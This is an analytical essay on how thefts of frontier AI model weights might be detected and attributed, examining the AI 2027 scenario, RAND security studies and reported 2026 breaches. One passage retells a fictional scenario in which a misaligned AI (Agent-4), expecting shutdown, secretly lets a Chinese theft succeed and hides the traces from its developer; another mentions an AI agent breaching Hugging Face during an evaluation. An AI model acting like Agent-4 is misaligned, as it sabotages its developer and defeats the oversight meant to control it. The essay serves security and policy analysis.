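# Detection and attribution of AI model theft in scenarios and forecasts

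## What detecting and attributing a theft of model weights involves

Theft of model weights is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The weights are the numbers a model learns over weeks or months of training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Detection is the victim's discovery that a theft has happened, and attribution is its judgement of who did it. In forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, one state often steals another's best model. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, the American victim notices the theft within hours and blames China almost at once. Companies and governments have decades of experience with detection and attribution from ordinary espionage, but hardly any publicly known experience with the theft of weights from frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models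 of their time.

### What the thief takes

Weights attract thieves because they hold the result of nearly everything a developer has paid for. RAND (2024), a detailed study by an American research organisation of how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. These figures are dated, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is the reason to steal one. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, some chips and the model's architecture, which is the structure that engineers fix before training. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

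A state has further reasons. A copy on its own machines runs without the developer's restrictions and without the developer watching how people use it, and the developer cannot recall it. For a government whose own companies trail, a copy could also wipe out a rival's lead (the number of months by which one project is ahead of another in capability) in a single operation. What it gets is a snapshot, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the know-how behind the models, which sits in code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A thief with the weights alone still lacks much of that. The weights are a more definite sort of secret: a set of files, terabytes in size, whose bulk, RAND assumes, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. (Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers,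 which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes, takes no files at all.)

A developer whose model weights are copied still has its files, and its service runs as before. When someone uses a stolen access key, the password that lets a program call a model over the internet, the calls show up in the victim's traffic and then in its bills. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a case, traced by the cloud security firm Wiz, in which someone used a company's stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to an Amazon AI service in 30 hours, at the company's expense. A thief who runs copied weights on its own machines adds nothing to the victim's traffic or bills, so the victim has to find traces of the copying or of what the thief does with the copy.

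### Noticing, judging, naming and responding

In a story these four steps can fall in a single scene. In practice they call for different evidence, and different people take them.

Detecting a theft is mostly the job of a company's security staff. It involves noticing an intruder and separately determining whether the intruder copied the weights.

Technical attribution means judging who was responsible. Analysts compare tools, infrastructure, timing and any intelligence they can get, then reach a private conclusion with more or less confidence. A victim can be very good at detecting an intrusion and still be unable to attribute it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal systems. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the company's own anomaly detection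 caught the intrusion, and its staff studied a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They still did not know which language model had driven the attack. The answer came on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) published a statement that tied the incident to an evaluation of its own models. An intelligence service would be very unlikely to disclose its role in this way.

Executives and ministers decide on public attribution, which means naming the culprit, and they may prefer to keep quiet even when they believe they know who it is. Whether to respond is a separate decision. A government can sabotage a rival's project without accusing anyone in public, or accuse a country and do nothing more.

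*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second. Some of the contributors work for firms that sell security services. The paper's disclosure lists red-teaming, auditing, partnerships and standards, but not deterrence, as recommendations that could bring one of those firms business. Deterrence depends on detection and attribution, because a state that expects the victim not to notice a theft, or not to know whom to blame, has little to fear from a declared policy of punishment.

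### Four situations

Depending on how far the victim gets, a theft falls into one of four situations.

- A hidden theft is one the victim does not know about. Example: a foreign service copies the weights in March, and the developer goes on believing that nobody else has them.
- An unattributed theft is one the victim knows about but cannot confidently pin on anyone. Example: the developer finds proof of the copying, and its investigators cannot decide between two states and a criminal gang.
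- A privately attributed theft is one whose author the victim believes it knows but does not name. Example: a president's advisers are confident which agency did it, and the government says nothing.
- A publicly attributed theft is one the victim openly blames on a named actor. Example: the government announces the theft and accuses a particular country.

A theft can move from one situation to another as evidence comes in, sometimes years later. The definitions also cover cases where the victim is mistaken. For example, a government may publicly attribute the theft to the wrong country after being deceived by a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's work.

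The victim is also two parties, a company and its government, which may know different things. Before the developer suspects anything, an intelligence agency could learn from its spying abroad that a rival has the weights. Gekker and colleagues list the sharing of classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories among the mechanisms that the field still needs to build, so a warning might not reach the company quickly. Until it did, the developer would be unaware of a theft that the state, which might retaliate, already knew about.

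### Attacker classes and security levels

How likely each situation is depends heavily on who the thief is. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each including the abilities of the classes below it. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5.

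The two highest classes, OC4 and OC5, are the relevant ones for theft by a state. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which RAND puts at up to the equivalent of 100 people with experience in a range of relevant professions, working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. OC5 covers those institutions' top priorities, with up to the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on up to $1 billion and using infrastructure and access the state has built over decades. RAND notes that even the most advanced states seldom mount OC5 operations, but a state might do so to steal a rival power's best model.

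These classes simplify a continuum. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights, and had the experts estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each class. By these estimates, eight routes were infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for one or both of the state-level ones. The experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least reliable for thefts by states.

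The security levels rank systems by which attackers they should stop, so a level alone does not give the odds that a developer would notice an attacker who succeeds. The top level, SL5, is also hard to reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out an SL5 design for facilities that run trained models. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, which are awkward for a company that serves the public online and often updates its products.

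### The public record

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing research by more than 100 contributors, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Before then, however, weights had leaked in other ways. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites reports on a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. These leaks soon became public, so nobody had to investigate to find out that they had happened.

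In October 2026, intruders twice broke into systems at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the breaches on October 6 and 24. According to Infobae, its early bulletin reported no evidence of access to models. The company published an update on November 9, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data that the intruders reached.

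Press accounts differ on which Fireworks AI breach exposed the models. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, it was the first. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, connects "datasets and other AI-related data" with the second. If UNN is right, Fireworks took 34 days after learning of the intruder on October 6 to say publicly that models were involved.

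Attribution was also uneven. Greig reports that investigators traced the first breach to "a well-known, financially motivated cybercriminal group", which he does not name. UNN reports that nobody had yet identified who was behind the latest one. By early November, Wiz had counted at least 14 AI platforms with security incidents in about a month. It found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute all the incidents to a single group.

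This differs considerably from the theft that scenario writers have in mind. The weights were unfinished and belonged to customers of a service provider, the intruders wanted access keys to resell, and access does not prove that anyone kept a copy. A confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state would be a far larger event, and neither Bengio and colleagues nor the coverage of the October breaches reports one. But it is no longer safe to claim outright that nobody has ever accessed a company's private weights.

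### Why an empty record is weak evidence

A theft of model weights is publicly confirmed only if someone notices the intruder, establishes that the intruder copied the weights, and publishes enough detail to convince outsiders. We would see no publicly confirmed thefts if nobody had stolen a frontier model, but also if a foreign intelligence service had copied one and the developer never found out or told only its government.

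Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, and concludes that anyone who counts only detected operations will systematically underestimate the advanced ones. The testimony is hard to check, since the six government security specialists among the 32 interviewees cannot publish what they know. Some of the attacks they had in mind may also have been carried out by their own side. Still, there is little doubt that counting only detected operations leads to an underestimate of advanced ones.

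Investigators can also be too busy to take a case. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms, most of which reported steep increases in breaches in October 2026. The head of one firm, Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had between January and June. Some of the victims turned away may never learn exactly what the intruders took.

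A little arithmetic shows how much the silence is worth. Let q be the probability that an observer gave to a theft before looking at the record, and p the probability that such a theft, had it happened, would by now have a confirmed public account. After finding no such account, the observer should put the probability of a theft at

q(1 − p) / (1 − qp).

If q, the probability of a theft before considering the silence, is 30% (a number chosen only for illustration), the effect of the silence depends on p, the chance that a victim would notice a theft and disclose it. If p is 90%, the silence lowers the probability of a theft to about 4%. If p is 20%, it lowers it only to about 26%. People who disagree about p will therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same lack of reports. Silence is stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. With p at 20%, a single theft has an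 80% chance of staying out of the record, while the chance that five independent thefts all stay out is about a third.

The value of p also depends on the thief. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and a reseller of stolen access generates traffic on someone else's account. An intelligence service that wants a model for its own use does not need to do either, so the lack of recorded thefts is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen models than that spies have not. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Fireworks all published accounts of embarrassing breaches in 2026, Fireworks within three days of discovering its first, which is a reason to set p somewhat higher for thefts that a company notices. However, a government that suspected a foreign state might well ask the company to keep quiet.

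## The view that a theft would be noticed and blamed quickly

No theft of a frontier model by a state has been confirmed, so forecasters have to imagine how the victim would find out. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story that runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of AI far beyond human ability in December 2027. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. To be as concrete as possible, its writers picked one outcome at every turn, even when they were very unsure. Readers therefore can't tell from the story alone which events the writers thought nearly certain and which only a little likelier than the alternative. There is slightly more evidence of their views on how the theft would be discovered, because one of them published a security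 supplement that cites a poll on the question.

### The theft in the story

In mid-2026 the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival DeepCent. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and regularly pass on its research ideas. Stealing the weights is harder because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-protected server. OpenBrain has reached SL3, the security level meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. The Chinese services think they can steal the weights with help from their spies, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security.

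China's leaders therefore argue about when to use their one chance. Stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, could speed up their research by nearly 50%. A later model would be worth more, but by then OpenBrain's security may be too good to breach.

The Chinese government waits before stealing a model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more computing power). In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but they come too late to prevent the theft. Beijing orders it, and early one morning a copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic flags an unusual transfer. Company leaders tell the White House, and the signs of a state-level operation are "unmistakable".

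The theft in this account is "fast but non-covert", and its active part takes less than two hours. However, the thieves also fool or disable live monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the alert that morning.

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and their first priority is to prevent another theft. The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then China has concentrated 40% of its AI computing power at one site and cut that site off from outside networks, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. The US and China both move military forces around Taiwan.

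The story explains how the theft was discovered better than it explains why China was blamed. The White House would know from unmistakable signs of a state operation that some state was responsible. But the story does not describe the evidence that pointed to China, even though Russia is trying to steal the same model at the same time. The scenes that follow include no public accusation, so within the story the attribution is private.

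In *AI 2027*, the Americans notice a theft of model weights on the morning it happens. By May, three months later, officials are satisfied that the weights are secure for the time being. According to a footnote, OpenBrain has closed many of the fast connections out of its data centres, and its newest model, Agent-3, is about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. These limits might not stop an OC5 operation, which China could mount. But with thorough inspections of the data centres and American spies on high alert, the intelligence agencies "are confident that they would at least know in advance" if China were preparing one.

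The authors do not think that espionage in general gets noticed. While officials congratulate themselves on the weights, one spy is still passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing, and the Americans catch that spy only in August, after they start wiretapping employees. They say that code and research secrets are much easier to steal than weights, and that such thefts are much harder to detect. Their confidence is therefore specific to weights and depends a lot on how big the files are.

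### The same morning, a month, or even odds

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, forecasts in its supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), that the Americans would find out noticeably later than they do in the story. Respondents to the poll he cites were even less confident of a quick discovery.

| Where | When the United States finds out | Who finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The story in *AI 2027* | The same morning | OpenBrain, then the White House |
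| Dean's forecast | Within a month | The US government |
| The poll behind that forecast | 46.9% chance of under a month | The US government |

Ten people answered the poll at an online session on AI security forecasting in January 2025. Dean describes the participants in his polls as security professionals. They estimated a 46.9% chance that, if a state steals frontier model weights from the United States in 2027, the American government "will find out about the theft in under a month".

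Dean says he adjusted this "up slightly" because the scenario assumes that the government will be watching AI companies more closely by 2027, so he expects the government to find out within four weeks. He gives no adjusted figure, but it is presumably a little over 50%. His reason is fair, but the adjustment turns an outcome that the participants thought slightly unlikely into the expected one, and in the story it happens within the first few hours.

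I would treat the poll result as only "about even odds". If 46.9% is a plain average, one participant answering 31 points higher would have brought it to 50%. The question also had only one cut-off, at one month. Discovery within hours cannot be more likely than discovery within a month, and is probably much less likely, so the poll gives the same-morning version very little support. It also doesn't show how the other 53% divides between later discovery and no discovery.

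Nobody asked the participants who would be blamed. In another question in the same session, China was already known to be the culprit. The participants gave a 32.8% chance that, if the government found out that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, it would intervene urgently to raise security to SL5 within six months. For events to match the story, the government has to discover the theft quickly and also conclude quickly that China was responsible. As an illustration, suppose that a government that learned of the theft within a month had a 70% chance of also naming the right state with confidence in that time. The chance of both would be 0.469 × 0.7, or about 33%. Whatever number replaces 70%, the combined chance cannot exceed the 46.9% chance of learning of the theft within a month.

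An earlier poll in the supplement asked 27 people at a November 2024 workshop whether a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Of these, 21 agreed and 2 disagreed. The two polls are not directly comparable, since this one counts people who agree and the other gives a probability. But the security people Dean consulted seem to have been more sure that a state would steal a model than that the American government would hear about it promptly.

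### Why the victim might notice

The best argument for quick discovery starts with the size of the files. Dean forecasts that a frontier model's weights will take up about 10 terabytes in April 2027. He says stealing research secrets takes about a million times less traffic than stealing weights, though his figures (1 kilobyte a month against 2 terabytes) imply a ratio of about two billion. A spy can memorise a kilobyte, but a thief who wants the weights has to move a lot of data past any monitoring.

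A large model size helps detection much more if the developer also limits how fast data can leave. In the story, OpenBrain closes its fast connections only after the theft, so the theft takes less than two hours in February but would take more than three months by May, giving a monitor far more opportunity to notice it. This protection would weaken if models got smaller, and Dean expects them to shrink to about 5 terabytes by December 2027.

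A second reason for optimism is that AI systems can do the watching. A company cannot pay people to read all its network traffic, but it can run copies of a model that never stop. The developer with the best model should also have the best monitors. Dean measures skill at hacking by a "hacking horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a top team of five people. He forecasts horizons of 24 hours for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent in April 2027, and of 400 and 100 hours in August. He uses these figures to forecast sabotage, but a similar gap might well exist between the victim's monitors and the thief's tools. (Finding weaknesses is a different skill from spotting unusual traffic, so the inference is not a strong one.)

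Automated monitoring detected the intruder in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 but did not identify it. This is some evidence that such monitoring can work, but it fits the claim that a theft would be noticed quickly much better than the claim that it would be attributed quickly.

The best argument for quick blame is that few states could steal a model, and fewer have the chips to do much with it. In *AI 2027* Russia steals research secrets from American companies but gets little out of them, since it has no notable project of its own. A government that discovered a theft would therefore look first at states with the skill, the motive and enough computing power, and in the story China is the obvious one. I think this is a good reason to suspect China but a much weaker reason to be confident, because the government would suspect China on these grounds whoever had taken the weights.

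### Why the thief might not mind

The other half of the case is that the thief may have little to gain by hiding. The authors do not make this argument step by step, but their dates and assumptions support it.

The most important assumption is a fast takeoff, meaning that AI goes from matching the best human programmers to far surpassing people at everything in a short time. In the story this takes nine months, from March to December 2027. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains why he expects a takeoff of about a year even if computing power does not grow. AI researchers asked how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power mostly answered "somewhat faster", and he argues that such small gains compound. If he is right, a stolen model is valuable at first but worth much less within months, because its original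 owner will have a far better one.

We can write the thief's choice as a simple comparison. Suppose that:

- a quiet theft takes d months longer than an open one;
- each month of earlier use is worth v to the thief;
- being noticed costs the thief c, through retaliation and lost access;
- the quiet method has a probability s of staying unnoticed, while the victim always notices the open one.

Then the open theft is the better choice when

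v × d > s × c.

The assumptions in *AI 2027* favour open theft on nearly every term. A fast takeoff makes v large. Thieves who expect OpenBrain to detect them whatever they do will think s is small. The value of c is small too, because they expect only one chance, and so have little future access to lose, and because they have moved much of their computing power somewhere hard to attack.

In the scenario, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, and Dean puts DeepCent's pace at the end of 2026 at 1.5 times what people could manage without AI. If Agent-2 did as much for DeepCent as for OpenBrain, getting it three months later would set DeepCent back about 4.5 months of progress at the unaided human pace, since 3 × (3 − 1.5) = 4.5. DeepCent has less computing power, so the actual loss would be smaller. By comparison, Dean forecasts that American sabotage will reduce DeepCent's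 research pace by only about 3% in April 2027, but by 10% in August and 40% in December, so a thief who looked further ahead might worry more about provoking the Americans.

A thief can also keep running a stolen model after the victim finds out, while sabotage depends more on staying hidden. Dean expects both countries to prioritize covert sabotage at first, because a bug that the other side has not found can keep slowing its research for weeks or months. So it is consistent to expect the same intelligence service to take much more care to hide sabotage than theft.

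The argument depends heavily on a quiet theft being slower. If d is zero, the left side of the comparison is also zero, and any chance of staying hidden makes the quiet method better. The authors do not say how much longer a quiet operation would have taken, and in their story the Chinese services have had years to prepare one. The argument also weakens if progress is slower. The authors think the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed it would take about five years, and a three-month delay would matter far less.

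In *AI 2027*, the Chinese services expect OpenBrain to notice the theft, so they do not bother to hide it, which is partly why OpenBrain notices. The February alert is therefore almost no evidence of how well OpenBrain's monitoring would work against patient thieves who tried to stay hidden.

### One theft or several

AI 2027 has China steal only Agent-2. Its authors have since said that stopping at one theft was a toss-up when they wrote the story, and that they find it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. They stopped at Agent-2 mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another attempt harder and slower, and because China, which stays only two to three months behind through 2027, would gain too little to justify the extra effort. One person who commented on the draft before its release guessed that China would probably have taken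 the full weights of a later model as well.

The case for stealing openly is weaker if several thefts are possible. A service that expects to steal the next model too has access to protect, which raises c, the loss from being noticed. China is also limited to one theft partly because the theft is discovered quickly. OpenBrain closes its connections, and the government sends in security staff, because they know about the theft in February. If they had not known, China would have faced weaker defences when Agent-3 was ready, and its leaders could have expected more than one chance.

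AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes two thefts, and the victim notices only one of them. Three American companies are close competitors, and China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as it did in the group's earlier scenario. The theft is "not subtle", and the White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies.

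The unnoticed theft happens in October, by which time OpenBrain relies heavily on its newest model, Agent-4, for cybersecurity. Agent-4 has developed its own goals, expects the company to shut it down, and decides to let the next Chinese attempt succeed. It covers the tracks so well that the theft goes "entirely undetected", and even the hackers do not know they had help. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common in this version, so the thieves are not holding back for a single attempt.

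The October theft is fictional, so it is not evidence that such a theft would happen, and it requires an AI that is actively working against its developer. Readers who think such an AI unlikely can reasonably set the scenario aside. But it shows a weak point in the argument from AI monitoring, which assumes that the monitor is on the company's side. A developer that hands its security to its most capable model is relying on that model's loyalty as well as its skill.

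In early November the American government still does not know that China has Agent-4, but its intelligence agencies have noticed that DeepCent's best model is vastly more capable than the one it had less than two months earlier. The President responds by selling most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival American company so that the United States can catch up.

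## The view that a capable intelligence service would steal quietly or deniably

The October theft in AI Futures Project's scenario stays hidden because OpenBrain's own AI conceals it. A capable intelligence service would also have ordinary reasons to hide a theft or deny involvement. The usual objections to the conspicuous theft in *AI 2027* start from these reasons.

People often confuse secrecy with deniability. A thief who wants secrecy hopes the victim will not notice the theft, while one who wants deniability accepts that the victim may notice and sets up the operation so that the sponsor can credibly deny involvement.

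| What the thief wants | Open theft | Deniable theft | Hidden theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access for stealing the next model | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Kept |
| No retaliation | Unlikely | Depends on how sure the victim is | Yes, while the theft stays hidden |
| A victim who misjudges its lead | No | Partly: it knows someone has the model, but not who | Yes |

Few critics of *AI 2027* have argued at length that a capable intelligence service would steal quietly, or that it would steal deniably. A full argument has to start from what intelligence services generally want, which is to keep their sources and avoid consequences for their actions. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* helps with this by briefly listing a thief's incentives, though he calls the post hastily written and says he spent about an hour polishing it.

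### Why a thief would want secrecy

Getting people into a company takes years, and a service that has managed it wants to keep them there. Dean's forecast expects around 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to the company's most useful research secrets through 2026, and the share of them leaking to the other side to peak at 1% that year. That would give China about 20 sources. By May 2027 the story has one spy left. Dean attributes the lockdown partly to AI doing more of the research, so that fewer people need access, and partly to government intervention, which the stolen weights helped prompt. The loud theft therefore probably made China lose some of its sources sooner, but it was not the only reason it lost them.

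Access to the company's computers matters in the same way, and its value depends on whether the service expects to steal another model. One early reader called it naive to think that China could steal weights no more than once or twice, but admitted to having studied the subject less than the scenario's writers. That reader was objecting to the limit on repeat thefts, not to how quickly the Americans noticed one, and relied partly on distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. The commenter on the draft who expects China to steal a later model as well gave a different reason: models may turn out smaller and easier to compress than the scenario assumes, which would make limits on outgoing traffic less useful. That commenter also noted that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good in December 2027, so two thefts could already take two of the three.

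Banerjee thinks thieves might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after a theft, but he would not be surprised if they got many, because security is hard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic. His 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. An intelligence service that believed this would expect more chances to steal, and would have a strong reason to protect them by staying hidden.

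A hidden theft also avoids retaliation. Banerjee notes that a state known to have stolen a frontier model from the United States would suffer diplomatically. In *AI 2027*, the retaliatory American cyberattacks do DeepCent little immediate harm. By August, though, the White House has tightened chip export restrictions and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres physically. Officials take these steps because of the race as a whole, but a government that already knows about one theft probably needs less persuading.

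The White House also prepares in case America's lead is threatened. It could take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. If China secretly had Agent-2, it would have a good reason to avoid provoking this. American officials would keep planning as if they were about six months ahead, when most of that lead had gone. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making AI safe and a lead of one or two months leaves none, so a victim that misjudged its lead might spend longer on safety than its real lead allowed.

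Some people think China already has this kind of access. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that American AI companies are "fully penetrated" and that China gets "nightly downloads" of their research and code. Andreessen is not talking about weights. His assumption reflects how some people in the industry see the problem, but it is poor evidence of what has happened.

### Why a thief would want deniability

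Deniability creates doubt about whom to punish, which could make a government hesitate or leave its allies unconvinced. It does little to preserve the thief's access, because a developer that learns its weights were copied will close the security gaps whoever was responsible.

An intelligence service could work through contractors or criminals, who also steal on their own account. Nothing suggests that a state was behind the Fireworks AI breach, which investigators traced to a criminal group. But if a state had quietly bought a copy of a model from such a group, the investigators might well have found the same evidence. This would be risky for the service, because the group could sell the model to another state or sell information about the deal.

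A capable intelligence service could use an insider. The theft in *AI 2027* relies on an employee's legitimate access, and the employee may be willing, coerced or unaware. Investigators would probably identify that employee before any foreign agency, and an employee who stole for money can look a lot like one who was recruited. Aschenbrenner mentions a Chinese national who took AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and whose arrest the Attorney General announced only in 2024. A case like that leaves open whether anyone in a government asked for the code. However, an arrested insider could tell investigators about the service, so it would do best with someone who did not know whom they were helping or who had already left the country.

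A state could also let people assume that its own companies had built the stolen model. This is more believable when the gap in AI between the two countries is small. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a newsletter article from July 2026, relays a prediction by Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, that China would match Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, before the end of the year, though the article says he might be off by a few months. Tang has an interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, a Chinese model that equalled a recent American one would not look suspicious for long. The explanation would be less believable in AI 2027, because DeepCent starts about six months behind and would have to explain a sudden jump.

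But the thief might never need to explain the stolen model, because it could keep the model out of sight. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia would not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer could undercut it. The developer could also recognise its own model if a thief offered it to the public. For example, it could train the model to react to a secret passphrase, then test a suspected copy with that phrase. This is one kind of model fingerprint, a property that identifies a copy. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model and running it privately to speed up research, which would also be less likely to expose the thief.

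If the developer did somehow find traces of its model in a rival's, the rival could admit to something milder. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some of its habits, and American companies already accuse Chinese firms of distillation. Owning up to that would explain some of the resemblance without conceding that anyone had broken in. (A service could go further and lay a false trail to a third country, at the risk of making two enemies if the victim saw through it.)

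### Where the story does not quite fit

The Chinese service in *AI 2027* keeps spies inside OpenBrain for years, yet it sets off an alarm on the morning it steals the weights. The scenario treats these as different problems because terabytes of weights are much harder to take unnoticed than ideas and code. Years of hidden spying are evidence that the service is patient and well placed, but little evidence of whether it could move the weights unnoticed.

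The details of the theft itself are harder to reconcile. In an expandable box beside the story, the thieves fool or disable live monitoring, but in the main text a monitor raises the alarm. Perhaps OpenBrain has several monitors and the thieves fooled or disabled only some of them. The two versions may also have diverged when Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging.

The most likely explanation is that the thieves only wanted to delay the alarm until they had finished, and cared little what happened afterwards. The box describes a set of "smash and grab" thefts, and the alarm does not stop the Chinese from getting the whole model. On this reading, the monitoring fails for an hour or two and then works, which is consistent with both passages. The story then leaves open whether the same service could have stayed hidden for three months if it had tried.

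The box and the story are least consistent about blame. The thieves use an insider's access and disguise the route by which the data reaches China, as a service that wanted to deny the theft might. Yet the Americans quickly decide that China is responsible. The disguise may have had another purpose, such as keeping OpenBrain from cutting off the transfer. Or the Americans may have learned the truth from their own spies, since Dean expects the United States to have some inside China's project until May 2027. That would explain the quick blame well, but the story does not mention it.

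The Chinese leaders' reasoning is also a little odd, because they worry that they will get only one chance to steal the weights and then steal them in a way that makes a second chance less likely. By August they have lost their last spy and DeepCent is two months behind. Its AIs speed up its research by a factor of 10, while American AIs speed up American research by a factor of 25. Some advisers suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting someone physically into a data centre, but a service that had kept its access would have had easier options.

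AI 2027 may have the Americans detect the theft because that makes a better story. SE Gyges, a blogger, debates a defender of the scenario in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and complains that its "techno-thriller content" about China overwhelms its message about safety. Gyges objects mainly to the arms-race framing, which he thinks suits OpenAI, and not to how the Americans find out, but his complaint is also relevant to the theft. An alarm at dawn gives the writers a scene, a culprit and a reason for the President to act, and they would have very little to narrate if nobody noticed the theft. This matters more than it would for most fiction because Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read AI 2027.

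A defender can answer that the writers were trying to predict and explicitly said they were not recommending anything. This fairly answers the charge of propaganda, but it does little to address the narrower worry, because a writer who has to choose one outcome at each step can honestly choose the one that is easier to tell as a story.

A reader in the discussion of Gyges's original essay, *AGI probably not 2027*, found the scenario's American executive branch implausibly far-sighted. One of the scenario's writers replied that they had meant to depict a bumbling government pushed around by lobbyists and chief executives. Yet this government handles the theft surprisingly well. Within a few months it knows what China took, has retaliated, and is satisfied that it has secured the weights. The company and its AI monitors may deserve most of the credit for raising the alarm, but they could not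 have supplied all of the evidence about China.

### What defenders of the loud theft can reply

The main reply is that secrecy takes time. Dean rates OpenBrain's protection of its weights by whether it could stop a theft that takes less than two months, so his ratings don't cover slower operations. But OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so a slow thief will end up with an outdated model. One of the scenario's defenders adds that operations lasting a month or more can happen only a few times before AI becomes very powerful.

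Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a Chinese operation that takes the opposite approach. In their story, set in 2028, Chinese operatives get into an American AI company and tamper with a coding model so that it writes software with subtle flaws. They keep the flaws rare enough to look normal, and the company's researchers take nine months to discover the tampering. This does not conflict with AI 2027 about how skilled the Chinese services are, because sabotage such as tampering depends on staying hidden much more than theft does.

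A hidden operation can also fail midway. Suppose that an open theft succeeds 90% of the time and that the victim always notices. A quiet theft takes three months, and in each month the victim has a 10% chance of discovering it before the thieves have finished. They then have only part of the model, which is worth almost nothing. The quiet theft succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Let c be the cost of discovery to the thief, as a share of what the model is worth. If the model keeps its value over the three months, the quiet theft is better when

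0.73 − 0.27c > 0.9 − c,

which means when c is more than about 23%. If the model loses a third of its value in that time, c has to be more than about 57%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service would have a 50% chance of stealing the next model if its first theft went unnoticed and a 10% chance if the victim noticed. If the next model is worth as much as this one, discovery would reduce the service's expected gain by 40% of a model's value through lost access alone. That loss is enough to make hiding worthwhile if progress is slow, but not if progress is fast, unless retaliation adds a good deal to it. So someone who accepts the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* can consistently think that China would steal openly there and quietly in a slower world.

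Later thefts may also be worth less than the critics assume. In August DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace despite having Agent-2, mainly because it has less computing power. A second stolen model would have helped, because OpenBrain's newest AIs speed up research much more than Agent-2 does, but DeepCent would still have been behind for lack of computing power.

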